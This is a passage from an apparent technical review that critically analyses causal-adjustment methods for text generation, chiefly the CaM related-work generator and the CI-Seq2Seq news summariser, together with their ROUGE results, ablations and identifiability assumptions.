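where ⊕ joins two vectors end to end and every entry of o_j equals log(j + 1). A small network then turns the sum of the earlier words' embeddings into six weights h_i1, …, h_i6 that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average

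e_i^itv = Σ_j h_ij e_i^(j).

Context-aware remapping is meant to fit the changed embeddings back into their context. It moves a window along them, lets the words in each window attend to one another, and keeps the updated embedding of the middle word. The equations as printed do not mask the words after the middle one, which a generator would not have written yet.

The last part, optimal intensity learning, mixes the original, intervened and remapped embeddings in proportions that the network computes from the original embedding. The method changes only the embeddings of words that open a sentence, about one word in 22.

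| In the formula | What it stands for | What CaM uses |
|---|---|---|
| x | Relations between the cited papers | The decoder's embedding of a word, which also reflects its position and the words before it |
| p(y \| x, c) | A probability for each possible phrase | An embedding for each sentence position |
| p(c) | How common each position is, regardless of x | Six weights computed from the text so far |
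| Σ over c | An average of probabilities | An average of embeddings, before the final softmax |
| p(y \| do(x)) | The result of that sum | A learned mixture of adjusted and unadjusted embeddings |

The weights are at best an estimate of p(c | the text so far). In the review example, updating the weights as the text grows was valid because a review keeps one category throughout and the updating starts from p(z). Sentence position, however, changes with every sentence, and the earlier text fully determines it. For example, after two finished sentences, the next word opens the third. A perfect predictor would therefore put all the weight on the true position, and the sum would reduce to p(y | x, c). This conditions on the order instead of adjusting for it, although conditioning is the more sensible target.

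However, training does not force the weights to be accurate. The only loss is the cross-entropy of the words in the passage, so the six weights can take any values that help predict those words. They are independent of the text only for the first word, because there are no earlier words to sum.

The average over positions also does less than the notation suggests. Because the layer is linear and the entries of o_j are all equal, the sum simplifies to

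e_i^itv = A e_i + b + m_i w, with m_i = Σ_j h_ij log(j + 1),

where the matrix A and the vectors b and w are learned. Everything the network computes about sentence order thus enters through a single number, m_i, the average log position. Weights of 41.5% on the first sentence and 58.5% on the third give m_i = log 3, and so does complete certainty that the word opens the second sentence. In the first case, the formula would mix phrases suited to a first sentence with phrases suited to a third. CaM computes exactly the embedding it would use for a second sentence.

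The backdoor adjustment formula has no setting for the strength of the intervention. Liu and colleagues add one in CaM because a full-strength intervention may conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. The network squashes three scores into the range from 0 to 1 and then applies a softmax, so each of the three embeddings gets a weight between 15.5% and 57.6%. Because the original embedding is always included, a full adjustment is impossible. The network can also cancel the primitive intervention entirely by learning a linear layer that returns e_i unchanged.

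Even an exact sum would not change what the network learns. *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (2023) shows this with a variational autoencoder on simulated data. When all of its parameters were trained on the adjustment objective, its estimate approached p(y | x) instead of p(y | do(x)). The method works only if the prior and the decoder stay fixed during that training. CaM trains all its parameters together to predict the next word, so, like DCVED, it has the same optimum as a generator without causal components.

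### Averaging inside a network and averaging its outputs

The order of operations matters too, because the backdoor formula applies the softmax at each position before averaging. Suppose a sentence opens with either "However" or "The", and is equally likely to be in either of two positions. The score of "However" relative to "The" is 4 at one position and −2 at the other. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12 for "However", so the backdoor formula gives their average, 0.55. Averaging the scores first gives 1, which the softmax turns into 0.73.

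The difference arises because a softmax works with exponentials. *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2020), a paper on labelling regions of images, describes the usual approximation, the normalized weighted geometric mean. This approximation replaces the average of the probabilities with a ratio of geometric means of the exponentials. A geometric mean of exponentials is the exponential of the average score, so the ratio equals the softmax of the average score. In the example, the odds of "However" are 54.6 to 1 at one position and 0.135 to 1 at the other. Their geometric mean is 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73.

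*Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) uses the same approximation in a generator and distinguishes it from an exact step. Averaging the inputs to a linear layer gives exactly the average of its outputs, but for the softmax this is only approximately true.

*CouCE* (2026), a system that learns to measure image similarity, still uses the approximation, on the grounds that the scores are nearly linear in the confounder. But linearity only justifies averaging the confounder before computing the scores, not averaging the scores before applying the softmax. The scores 4 and −2 are a linear function, 6z − 2, of a confounder z that is 1 or 0, and the error is still 18 percentage points.

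The error is small when the scores are close together. For example, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give an average probability of 0.72, while their average score gives 0.73. But when the scores are this close, the confounder barely affects the output, so there is little to adjust for. The approximation tends to be least accurate when the confounder has a large effect on the output, which is also when adjustment matters most.

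*A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment* (2022) predicts the expected value of a numerical outcome with a function that is linear in learned features of the confounder, so averaging those features inside the network gives exactly the same answer as averaging the predictions. A generator cannot use this shortcut because its word probabilities pass through a softmax, which is nonlinear.

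CaM is further from the formula than any of these systems. Its best version has four modules spread evenly through the decoder. One is at the end, but the embeddings from the other three pass through several nonlinear layers before they reach the softmax. Liu and colleagues nevertheless equate the weighted embedding with p(y | x, c) p(c). With only six positions, they could compute the sum exactly by running the decoder once per position and averaging the six output distributions.

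### Results on S2ORC and Delve

S2ORC and Delve both pair the abstracts of cited papers with the passage that discusses them. S2ORC covers many disciplines and has 126,000 training pairs, while Delve covers computer science and has 72,000. The abstracts for an average S2ORC passage contain 1,079 words, but CaM's input is limited to five abstracts and 440 words in total. With five abstracts, CaM must infer how the papers relate from the first 88 words of each.

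The numbers below are ROUGE F1 scores for single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) and the longest common subsequence (ROUGE-L). Longformer is a general model for long inputs. RRG builds a graph of the relations between the cited papers, and NG-Abs adds an objective for matching word sequences. TAG also receives information about the paper whose related-work section it writes.

| Dataset and score | CaM | TAG | NG-Abs | RRG | Longformer |
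|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2ORC, ROUGE-1 | 26.65 | 25.04 | 25.06 | 25.46 | 26.00 |
| S2ORC, ROUGE-2 | 5.40 | 5.68 | 5.18 | 4.93 | 4.96 |
| S2ORC, ROUGE-L | 24.62 | 23.02 | 22.33 | 22.97 | 23.20 |
| Delve, ROUGE-1 | 29.31 | 27.82 | 27.49 | 29.10 | 28.05 |
| Delve, ROUGE-2 | 6.17 | 6.16 | 5.93 | 4.94 | 5.20 |
| Delve, ROUGE-L | 26.61 | 25.50 | 24.56 | 26.29 | 25.65 |

CaM has the highest score in five of the six rows. Its clearest lead is 1.42 points, in ROUGE-L on S2ORC. On Delve, it leads by 0.21, 0.01 and 0.32 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much such scores vary by chance. TAG has a higher ROUGE-2 score on S2ORC, so the paper's statement that CaM performs best on both datasets is slightly too strong.

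That exception is new in the published version. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues left TAG out because of its extra input, and NG-Abs was also missing. They took the baseline scores from the RRG paper instead of running those systems. The learning rate changed from 0.01 in the preprint to 0.001 in the published version, but all six of CaM's scores stayed the same, so one of the rates is probably a misprint.

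None of the baselines in the table isolates the effect of CaM. The right comparison is the same transformer with the same BERT weights but without CaM, and the paper reports that model's ROUGE scores only in charts.

Fifteen students rated CaM, RRG and the plain transformer on 40 passages from S2ORC, using a scale from 0 to 3. CaM scored 2.38 for coherence, compared with 1.97 for the plain transformer and 2.10 for RRG. Its lead in informativeness was smaller (2.21, compared with 2.11 and 2.07), and RRG was slightly more succinct. Despite a plan in the preprint to include ratings from more people, the published version has the same ratings, but it adds a test in which participants answered three questions about each passage. They answered 41.6% correctly with CaM's text, 38.3% with the plain transformer's and 34.1% with RRG's. With only 120 questions, the gap of 3.3 points between CaM and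 the plain transformer could be due to chance.

The coherence result is the best evidence that CaM improves transitions, but it does not show that the improvement comes from causal adjustment, because CaM also adds attention layers and other parameters where transitions begin.

### The ablation

In the ablation of CaM, primitive intervention alone generally gave slightly lower ROUGE scores than the plain transformer. Combining it with remapping gave better results than remapping alone, and using all three parts gave the best results.

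Primitive intervention is the only part of CaM that comes from the backdoor formula, so its failure to help on its own is evidence against the causal account of CaM's success. A possible defence is that the test passages came from the same source as the training passages, and a successful adjustment should lower scores on such data. If so, primitive intervention alone should beat the plain transformer on shifted data, but this is untested because the robustness tests cover only the complete system.

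The better result for the combination with remapping is also hard to interpret because each primitive intervention adds a linear layer with more than a million weights. A version with the same layer but a constant in place of the position average would show whether sentence order contributes anything.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of modules from one to six. Four worked best on both datasets, and a decoder with only a few modules could do worse than one with none. Liu and colleagues suggest that too few modules do not intervene continuously enough. But the backdoor formula has only one sum, so once a network has averaged over sentence order, a second module should have nothing left to average.

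### Testing with reordered passages

CaM's evaluation, unlike DCVED's, includes tests under distribution shift. In one test, Liu and colleagues took 50 random samples, 15 from S2ORC and 35 from Delve, and reordered by hand the cited papers and the corresponding sentences of each reference passage. The plain transformer's ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores all fell. CaM's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores fell by less, and its ROUGE-L score rose.

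This shift suits the assumed graph because an arbitrary order no longer depends on the relations between the papers. But the researchers also deleted the transitional phrases from the reference passages because they no longer made sense in the new order. Those phrases are y, the outcome that the adjustment is supposed to improve. Writing a suitable "however" would not raise a generator's score, so the test measures how well the rest of the passage matches the reference.

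The deletion also makes the drop in scores hard to interpret. Rearranging whole sentences does not change which words a reference contains, so it cannot affect ROUGE-1 directly. The drop must come from the deleted phrases or from the new order of the input abstracts. A model would do well here if it were merely less sensitive to the order of its input. That property is useful, but it is not evidence of a causal estimate.

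The sample is also small. If the scores of individual passages have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over 50 of them has a standard error of 0.7 points, which is about CaM's lead over Longformer in ROUGE-1 on the full S2ORC test set. The only baseline is the plain transformer, so we don't know whether RRG or TAG would have been equally stable.

### Training on Delve and testing on S2ORC

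In the other test, the models trained on Delve and wrote passages for S2ORC. Both CaM and the plain transformer lost accuracy, and CaM stayed ahead. To compare the losses, the researchers used CaM's relative lead,

(score of CaM − score of the transformer) / score of the transformer,

and found that it was larger on S2ORC than on Delve. They conclude that CaM has learned causal relations that make it more robust.

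A relative lead can grow without any gain in robustness, because it is divided by the baseline's score, which shrinks when scores fall. If the transformer drops from 25 to 15 points and CaM from 26 to 15.8, CaM has lost slightly more points (10.2 against 10), but its relative lead has grown from 4% to 5.3%. Comparing the points each model lost would be more informative, but the paper gives the scores only in a bar chart.

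Moving from Delve to S2ORC also changes much more than the link between order and relations. S2ORC includes disciplines other than computer science, and its passages are shorter, averaging 148 words compared with 181 in Delve. The backdoor formula does not correct for a change in p(y | x, c), and writers in other fields may well use different phrases for the same relation at the same position. Nobody measured whether sentence order and the relations between papers are less closely linked in S2ORC, so there is no reason to attribute CaM's advantage to removing that link. There is also no test in the opposite direction, from S2ORC to Delve.

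Liu and colleagues add a case study on methods for reducing the number of dimensions in data. CaM and the human author both began a sentence with "However", while the plain transformer began it with "The". The researchers compared which input words each model attended to when generating that word, and found CaM's more meaningful. But "However" is a common way to open a sentence, so its frequency could explain CaM's choice as easily as the content of the papers could. The rest of the sentence suggests that frequency is the explanation, because the human author wrote that linear methods fail when the data lie on or near a low-dimensional part of the space, whereas CaM wrote that "the data are not on a low dimensional space".

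### Later work on the task

Nobody seems to have replicated or reused CaM. Li and Ouyang list its data as available but not its code, and note that around half of the systems in their survey released neither models nor generated texts. They count CaM among the four systems out of twenty that try to predict the order or grouping of citations, although its six weights estimate the position of the current sentence and do not determine which paper comes next. They also warn that ROUGE does not correlate well with human judgement.

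*RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested GPT-5.5 and three other language models on related-work sections from 100 machine learning papers. Llama-3-8B had the highest ROUGE-L of any system, 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it worked without a list of papers to cite and so could not earn any credit for its citations. GPT-5.5 scored at most 0.140, even when it received exactly the papers that the human authors had cited. Differences of a point or less between CaM and its rivals are therefore weak evidence of which system relates papers to each other better.

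The benchmark includes a prompt-based version of TAG but not CaM. One of its measures, which comes closer to CaM's original concern, compares how often the generated and human-written sections cite papers for purposes such as pointing out a difference or extending a method. With the authors' own citations, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.35 and 0.48 on this measure, where 1 is a perfect match with the human-written section.

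## Summarising news with separated causal and non-causal factors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Abstractive Text Summarization*, pursue the same goal as DCVED and CaM, but without the backdoor formula that those two methods start from. They designed their news summariser, CI-Seq2Seq, to separate the factors that cause a summary from everything else in the article, and to write the summary from those factors alone.

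Their example is an article about a lion's pregnancy that mentions Africa in passing. If "lion" and "Africa" often occur together in the training data, an ordinary summariser may put Africa in the summary although it is a side issue.

### A graph without an arrow from article to summary

The graph contains four latent factors:

- core content, the article's main points, which influences both the article and the summary;
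- side content, the inessential information, which influences only the article;
- document style, which influences only the article;
- summary style, which influences only the summary.

A confounder u, the article's topic, influences all four and so makes core and side content correlate.

The graph has no arrow from the article x to the summary y, so do(x) would cut every connection between them. Then p(y | do(x)) would equal p(y), the same distribution of summaries for every article, which is as useless for summarising as p(age | do(methylation)) was for predicting age. CI-Seq2Seq instead targets p(y | core content, summary style). These two factors are the only parents of y, so observing them gives the same distribution of y as setting them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that this distribution stays the same when the correlations between the factors change.

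The graph has no arrow from the article x to the summary y, which is debatable. Eisenstein counted summarisation among the tasks where someone writes the output from the input, which calls for that arrow. The graph fits better if a journalist writes both the article and the summary from the same notes.

Even if the graph is right, ordinary training does not necessarily fail. If an article's text always makes its core content clear, the side content adds no information about what the summary should cover, and p(y | x) does not depend on it for that purpose either. The correlation matters when the core content is unclear, or when the model has too little data or capacity to identify it.

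### The network and its four losses

CI-Seq2Seq starts from the weights of BART or PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder whose pretraining was designed for summarisation. The encoder condenses the article into a vector and combines it with an embedding of the article's topic to compute distributions for the core content (128 numbers), the side content (256) and the document style (128). Each article's topic is the most probable of five found by latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of topics.

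The network calculates the summary style by multiplying the document style by the compression rate (the length of the summary divided by the length of the article), rather than inferring it separately.

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The reconstruction loss makes one decoder reproduce the article from core content, side content and document style.
- The prediction loss makes another decoder write the summary from core content and summary style.
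- The divergence loss pulls the distributions of the codes towards a standard normal distribution.
- The content guidance loss pulls the core code towards an embedding of the article's main topics, those with an LDA probability above 0.25, and the side code towards an embedding of the remaining topics.

Five topics for a whole news corpus provide only coarse guidance. They might be enough to distinguish wildlife from politics, but probably not a lion's pregnancy from its habitat.

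A bigger problem is that both decoders also receive the encoded article through cross-attention. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use the attention weights to show which words of the article each decoder relies on. The summary decoder therefore still has access to the side content, and it computes p(y | x, core content, summary style). This design is understandable, since 128 numbers could hardly hold all the names and figures in a news article, but nothing forces the summary to come from the core code. The other decoder can likewise copy much of the article without using its codes. To give the codes more influence, the network replaces each decoder's first token with them and adds them to the decoder's final hidden states.

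### Finding the factors of a new article

At test time, CI-Seq2Seq draws 5 to 20 candidate codes from a standard normal distribution, keeps the candidate under which the reconstruction decoder gives the article the highest score, and takes 20 to 100 optimisation steps to raise that score. The summary decoder then receives the resulting core content and the document style multiplied by a chosen compression rate.

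This procedure comes from Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, who used it to classify images, for example of cats and dogs on grass or snow. An encoder's estimate of the factors depends on how often they occurred together in training, which may change in new data. The search relies only on p(x | factors), which should not change. If the decoder can reproduce the article through cross-attention, however, all codes explain it about equally well, and the search has little to go on. (Both papers maximise a sum that adds the squared size of the codes, which would reward large codes. They presumably meant to subtract it.)

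### What the theorem requires

Unlike DCVED, which had no guarantee that its codes would resemble the real confounder, CI-Seq2Seq has an identifiability theorem. Under this theorem, if the model fits the joint distribution of articles, summaries and topics exactly, each learned factor matches the true one without mixing in information from the others. The only differences are that the statistics describing a factor's components may be in a different order and shifted by a constant.

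The theorem relies on four assumptions. Each observed variable is a function of its factors plus independent noise. These functions are invertible, so without the noise one could recover the factors from the observed variables. Given the topic, the components of the factors are independent and follow distributions from the exponential family, such as the normal. Finally, the confounder takes enough different values, and the factors' distributions differ enough across those values.

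The last assumption comes from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019). Its theorem needs nk + 1 values of the observed extra variable, where n is the number of latent components and k is the number of statistics that describe each one. For a normal distribution whose mean and variance both change, k is 2. The core content alone has 128 components, so it would need 257 topics, or 129 if only the variance changed, but CI-Seq2Seq has five. The rank condition in CI-Seq2Seq's own theorem can hold with only four differences between topics, but the proof then inverts a matrix that needs at least as many differences as statistics.

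More topics would not be enough, because the network draws its codes from the same standard normal distribution whatever the topic. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a model with such a fixed prior is not identifiable. Rotating the codes does not change their distribution, and the decoder can undo the rotation. The fixed prior also contradicts the graph, in which the true core and side content correlate through the topic. A model that fitted the data perfectly with this prior would have independent core and side codes, so they could not match the true content.

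Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by learning a separate prior for each environment, or source of training data. They simulated data from five environments and gave the model each example's environment. The learned causal factors then had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true ones, and the non-causal factors had an average correlation of 0.71. When they pooled the environments, these averages fell to 0.71 and 0.41.

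The assumptions about the observed variables also fail, because words are discrete and cannot have a little noise added to them. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their result extended to discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that identification may be possible in that case. The topics also cannot be an invertible function of the core content. A mixture of five topics has only four free numbers, and no continuous function can compress the 128 numbers of the core content into four without losing information. The proof needs this inverse to separate the core content from the rest of the article.

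Newer theory has not closed the gap. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) covers observations of mixed types, but its latent variables are discrete, while those in CI-Seq2Seq are continuous. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that results like that of Khemakhem and colleagues hold only in the limit of infinite data and do not establish how much data is enough in practice. The evidence for CI-Seq2Seq therefore comes from its test scores.

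### Results on the home dataset

The experiments use two English news datasets. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/Daily Mail pairs articles with multi-sentence summaries. The table gives ROUGE scores for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset and score | BART | CI-Seq2Seq from BART | PEGASUS | CI-Seq2Seq from PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, ROUGE-1 | 45.02 | 48.17 | 47.11 | 51.07 |
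| XSum, ROUGE-2 | 21.65 | 25.41 | 24.32 | 28.68 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 36.56 | 40.24 | 38.98 | 44.04 |
| CNN/DM, ROUGE-1 | 43.84 | 45.05 | 42.23 | 44.48 |
| CNN/DM, ROUGE-2 | 20.95 | 22.01 | 20.01 | 22.88 |
| CNN/DM, ROUGE-L | 40.92 | 41.96 | 38.92 | 41.30 |

These gains are large for this literature, especially on XSum. The paper marks all of them as statistically significant except those of the PEGASUS version on CNN/Daily Mail, where the baseline was also unusually weak. *TriSum* (2024) reports a ROUGE-L of 41.3 for PEGASUS on that dataset, the same as CI-Seq2Seq's score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspect that limiting articles to 512 tokens and summaries to 64 lowered PEGASUS's score in their experiments.

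Three students also rated summaries of 100 articles from each dataset on a five-point scale. On XSum, CI-Seq2Seq raised informativeness from 3.25 to 4.01 with BART and from 3.57 to 4.03 with PEGASUS. On CNN/Daily Mail, the gains were 0.89 points with BART and 0.20 with PEGASUS. The in-distribution improvement therefore appears in human ratings as well as in ROUGE scores.

### Transfer to the other dataset

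For the test under distribution shift, each model summarised 2,000 articles from the dataset it had not trained on.

| Transfer and score | BART | CI-Seq2Seq from BART | PEGASUS | CI-Seq2Seq from PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum to CNN/DM, ROUGE-1 | 25.10 | 25.49 | 28.14 | 30.37* |
| XSum to CNN/DM, ROUGE-2 | 6.87 | 7.61 | 9.76 | 11.24* |
| XSum to CNN/DM, ROUGE-L | 17.86 | 18.32 | 19.83 | 22.12* |
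| CNN/DM to XSum, ROUGE-1 | 21.42 | 23.92* | 20.87 | 21.75 |
| CNN/DM to XSum, ROUGE-2 | 3.78 | 4.86* | 3.88 | 4.05 |
| CNN/DM to XSum, ROUGE-L | 14.29 | 15.52* | 14.00 | 14.48 |

CI-Seq2Seq beats the model it started from in all four transfers. The asterisks mark significant improvements "over baselines", which may mean over both baselines at once. A result without an asterisk may therefore still be a significant improvement over the starting model.

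The gains that Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute to invariant causal relationships could also arise because the model summarises better on all data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, for a wide range of models, accuracy on data from the training distribution and accuracy on new data rise together under several natural shifts, though not all. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) fits a line through the scores of standard models to predict a model's score on shifted data from its score on data from the training distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) uses the term effective robustness for the amount by which a model beats this prediction.

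The gains in ROUGE-L over the starting model make a first comparison possible.

| Training data and starting model | Gain at home | Gain after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 3.68 (10.1%) | 0.46 (2.6%) |
| XSum, PEGASUS | 5.06 (13.0%) | 2.29 (11.5%) |
| CNN/DM, BART | 1.04 (2.5%) | 1.23 (8.6%) |
| CNN/DM, PEGASUS | 2.38 (6.1%) | 0.48 (3.4%) |

In three of the four cases, the gain shrinks after transfer, both in points and in per cent. A line through the two baselines trained on XSum predicts transfer scores of about 21 for CI-Seq2Seq with BART and 24 with PEGASUS, but they scored 18.3 and 22.1. For the models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, the equivalent line predicts about 14.4 for both, and they scored 15.5 and 14.5. A line through two points is a very rough guide, but it gives no sign of a general gain in robustness. Only BART's transfer from CNN/Daily Mail to XSum looks better than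 the in-domain scores would suggest.

Another way to measure robustness is to keep the test set fixed and calculate how many points a model loses when it is trained on a different dataset. On XSum, PEGASUS scores 38.98 after training on XSum and 14.00 after training on CNN/Daily Mail, a loss of 24.98 points. CI-Seq2Seq built on PEGASUS loses 29.56 points. On the same test set, BART loses 22.27 points and CI-Seq2Seq built on BART loses 24.72. On CNN/Daily Mail, CI-Seq2Seq loses slightly more than either starting model. ROUGE-1 shows the same pattern. A low baseline could inflate CaM's relative lead, but it cannot inflate this measure.

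A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates invariance. Shape determines the label, while colour agrees with the label in up to 98% of the training data but only 2% of the test data. An ordinary classifier's accuracy approaches 99% in training and falls to 14% in the test, while a classifier that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. The shape-only classifier is less accurate on the training distribution but more stable, whereas CI-Seq2Seq gains most on the distribution it was trained on. Real news corpora differ in many ways at once, so they are unlikely to give such a clean result, but CI-Seq2Seq's scores suggest that it is a better model rather than a more robust one.

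### How long should the summary be?

The appropriate summary length also differs between these datasets, and length affects ROUGE. Suppose the reference has 60 words and half of the words in the output match it. A 20-word output has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.25. A 40-word output with the same precision has an F1 of 0.40.

CI-Seq2Seq takes a compression rate as input. In training, this is the true ratio for each pair, calculated using the reference summary. At test time a user can choose the rate, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues do not state which rate they used for the scores in their tables. If they used each reference's true rate, the system had information about the reference that BART and PEGASUS lacked. If they chose a rate to suit the target dataset, that would also have helped with transfer.

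Some evidence suggests that length explains only a small part of the gains. In the paper's example, an article on fracking, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.7 lengthens the summary only from 19 words to 21. It also changes the content, from saying that the environmental risks are "very low" to saying that fracking can be done safely. However, a 20-word summary of a 400-word article has a rate of 0.05, so these rates were probably far outside the range in XSum, and the example is weak evidence about smaller changes. PtLAAM, a baseline that is also length-aware, beats BART's ROUGE-L by only 0.29 points on XSum and 0.05 on CNN/Daily Mail. Reporting the average length of each system's output would have largely settled the question.

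### Which parts of the system help

The ablations use a subset of XSum, on which the full system has a ROUGE-L of 33.87.

| Removed part | ROUGE-L | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Codes added to the final hidden states | 33.77 | −0.10 |
| Codes in place of the first token | 28.74 | −5.13 |
| Topic confounder | 33.45 | −0.42 |
| Content guidance | 33.14 | −0.73 |
| Link between the styles through the compression rate | 32.21 | −1.66 |

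The confounder is essential to the theorem, under which the factors cannot be separated if there is only one topic. Yet removing it lowers the score by less than half a point. The best number of topics in a search from 1 to 20 was also only five, although the theorem implies that there should be as many as possible. Of the three constraints, removing the one that supplies the compression rate lowers the score most, as one would expect if knowing the length helps.

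We cannot determine from the table which part helps with transfer, because it has no row for BART or PEGASUS on the same subset and all the scores are from XSum. It also lacks a version with one undivided code. Sun and colleagues included such a control, an autoencoder with the same number of parameters but no separation between causal and other factors. Separation raised accuracy by 2.1 to 3.0 points on animal photographs and coloured digits, but by only about one point on brain scans, which is within the variation between runs.

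That control matters more for CI-Seq2Seq, which adds about 256 million parameters to BART's roughly 400 million. Most of the new parameters presumably belong to the reconstruction decoder, which does not write the summary, so the gain need not come from size alone. But learning to reconstruct articles could improve the shared encoder whether or not the causal and non-causal codes are separate.

Tuning could also contribute. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for generalising to new image domains under equal conditions and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from this that much of the earlier progress came from inconsistent evaluation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran BART and PEGASUS themselves, but searched over many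 more settings for their own system.

### Later causal summarisers

The baselines were already losing relevance when CI-Seq2Seq appeared. *Machine Learning Information Retrieval and Summarisation to Support Systematic Review* (2024) cites a 2022 finding by Goyal and colleagues that GPT-3, without task-specific training on summaries, was competitive with fine-tuned summarisers. Because such a model is not fine-tuned on XSum or CNN/Daily Mail, neither counts as its in-distribution dataset.

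In later causal work on summarisation with a different aim, *Enhancing Factual Consistency in Text Summarization via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Ling, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop a summariser from writing what its language habits or irrelevant parts of the article suggest. The system, CoFactSum, estimates these influences with counterfactuals, partly by masking the source text, and adjusts the strength of the correction at each word. On two widely used datasets, its summaries were more factually consistent with the articles than those of several baselines. A similar test of CI-Seq2Seq on articles from the other dataset would address the lion example more directly than ROUGE does, because it would show whether the summary still contains claims that the article does not support.

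## Adjusting by changing or reweighting the training data

CI-Seq2Seq, DCVED and CaM all add parts to the network, but the backdoor formula does not require this. If the confounder z is independent of the input x in the training data, then p(z | x) equals p(z), and p(y | x) equals p(y | do(x)). An ordinary generator trained on such data learns p(y | do(x)) without a latent variable or a sum over z in its decoder.

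Real data seldom have this property, but researchers can create it. Landeiro and Culotta did something similar by discarding Twitter users, which wastes data. Other methods give more weight to rare combinations or generate new examples of them.

### Weights in place of a sum

Setting x strikes the factor p(x | z) out of the joint distribution. Dividing the joint distribution by that factor has the same effect:

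p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z) = Σ_z p(x, y, z) / p(x | z).

Inverse-propensity weighting gives each example a weight of 1/p(x | z), where p(x | z) is the propensity score. In training, one either multiplies each example's loss by its weight or samples examples with probabilities proportional to their weights.

For the thousand reviews of the worked example, the weights are as follows.

| Sentiment and category | Reviews | Propensity | Weight | Weighted reviews | Weighted mentions of food |
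|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, restaurant | 450 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 500 | 450 |
| Positive, other | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Negative, restaurant | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 500 | 450 |
| Negative, other | 450 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 500 | 50 |

Among the positive reviews, food now has 500 of 1,000 weighted cases, or 50%, as the formula requires.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 180 for the 500 positive reviews, so they give about as much precision as 180 equally weighted ones. If 99% of the positive reviews were of restaurants and 99% of the negative ones were not, five positive reviews would each have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 20. Any one of those five could then move the estimate by 10 percentage points.

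Weighting suits inputs with few values, such as a requested sentiment. For a summariser, x is a whole article, and nobody can accurately estimate the probability of an article given its topic. Bayes' rule avoids this problem, because p(x)/p(x | z) equals p(z)/p(z | x), which needs only a topic classifier. But the overlap problem recurs if the article reveals its topic, because p(z | x) is then close to 1 and every article on that topic gets about the same weight, p(z). Such weights make some topics more prominent in training but leave p(y | x) unchanged.

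### Random words and shuffled entities

Named entity recognition means finding the names and technical terms in a sentence and labelling each with a type, such as person, place or drug side effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *De-Bias for Generative Extraction in Unified NER Task*, treat it as text generation, using a model built on T5 that writes out a sentence's entities one after another. This handles cases that are awkward for other methods, such as finding "muscle fatigue" in "muscle pain and fatigue", where the two words aren't adjacent.

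They attribute the generator's errors to two confounders. One is the words already written. After writing "muscle pain", a generator may learn to predict "fatigue" from "pain" instead of from the second "muscle", and then miss the entity in a sentence that mentions only muscle fatigue. The other is the order of the entities. If the training target is always Stallone, Rocky, Rambo, the generator learns to predict Rambo from the other two but not Stallone from Rambo. In the assumed causal graph, the confounder N (the preceding words or the entity order) has arrows to both the sentence X and the output Y.

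Zhang and colleagues add two kinds of training examples. To deal with preceding words, they add an example for each entity whose target is one random word from the sentence followed by the entity. To deal with order, they shuffle all the entities except the last, feed them to the decoder as if it had generated them, and train it only on the first token of the last entity.

The arrow from N to X is hard to accept, because the sentence exists before anyone lists its entities, and their usual order comes from the sentence. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite an earlier system that lists entities as they occur in the text. *GenIE* (2021), which extracts facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, likewise orders the triplets by where their subjects appear in the input. The arrow therefore runs from X to N, and the preceding words are part of the output. If nothing else confounds X and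 the output, there is no backdoor path and p(y | do(x)) equals p(y | x). Conditioning on earlier words is not a mistake either, since the product of token probabilities is exact for any order of the entities.

The extra examples also don't follow the formula closely. The random word comes from the same sentence, so it still depends on x. At test time, the generator conditions on the text it has written so far and doesn't average over alternatives.

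There are simpler explanations of why such examples might help. The entities in a sentence form a set, so a generator trained on one order is penalised for giving the same entities in any other. *Doc2Dict* (2021) addresses this by using different random orders in each pass through the data, and reports gains over fixed orders without making a causal argument. Order can also carry useful information. In *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* (2022), informative orders, which tended to put specific labels before generic ones, worked better than random ones, and reversing them lowered F1 by 12% on average. *Enhancing Few-shot NER with Prompt Ordering based Data Augmentation* (2023) argues that random shuffling gives one sentence several correct outputs with no clear criterion to distinguish them, and orders the entities by type instead.

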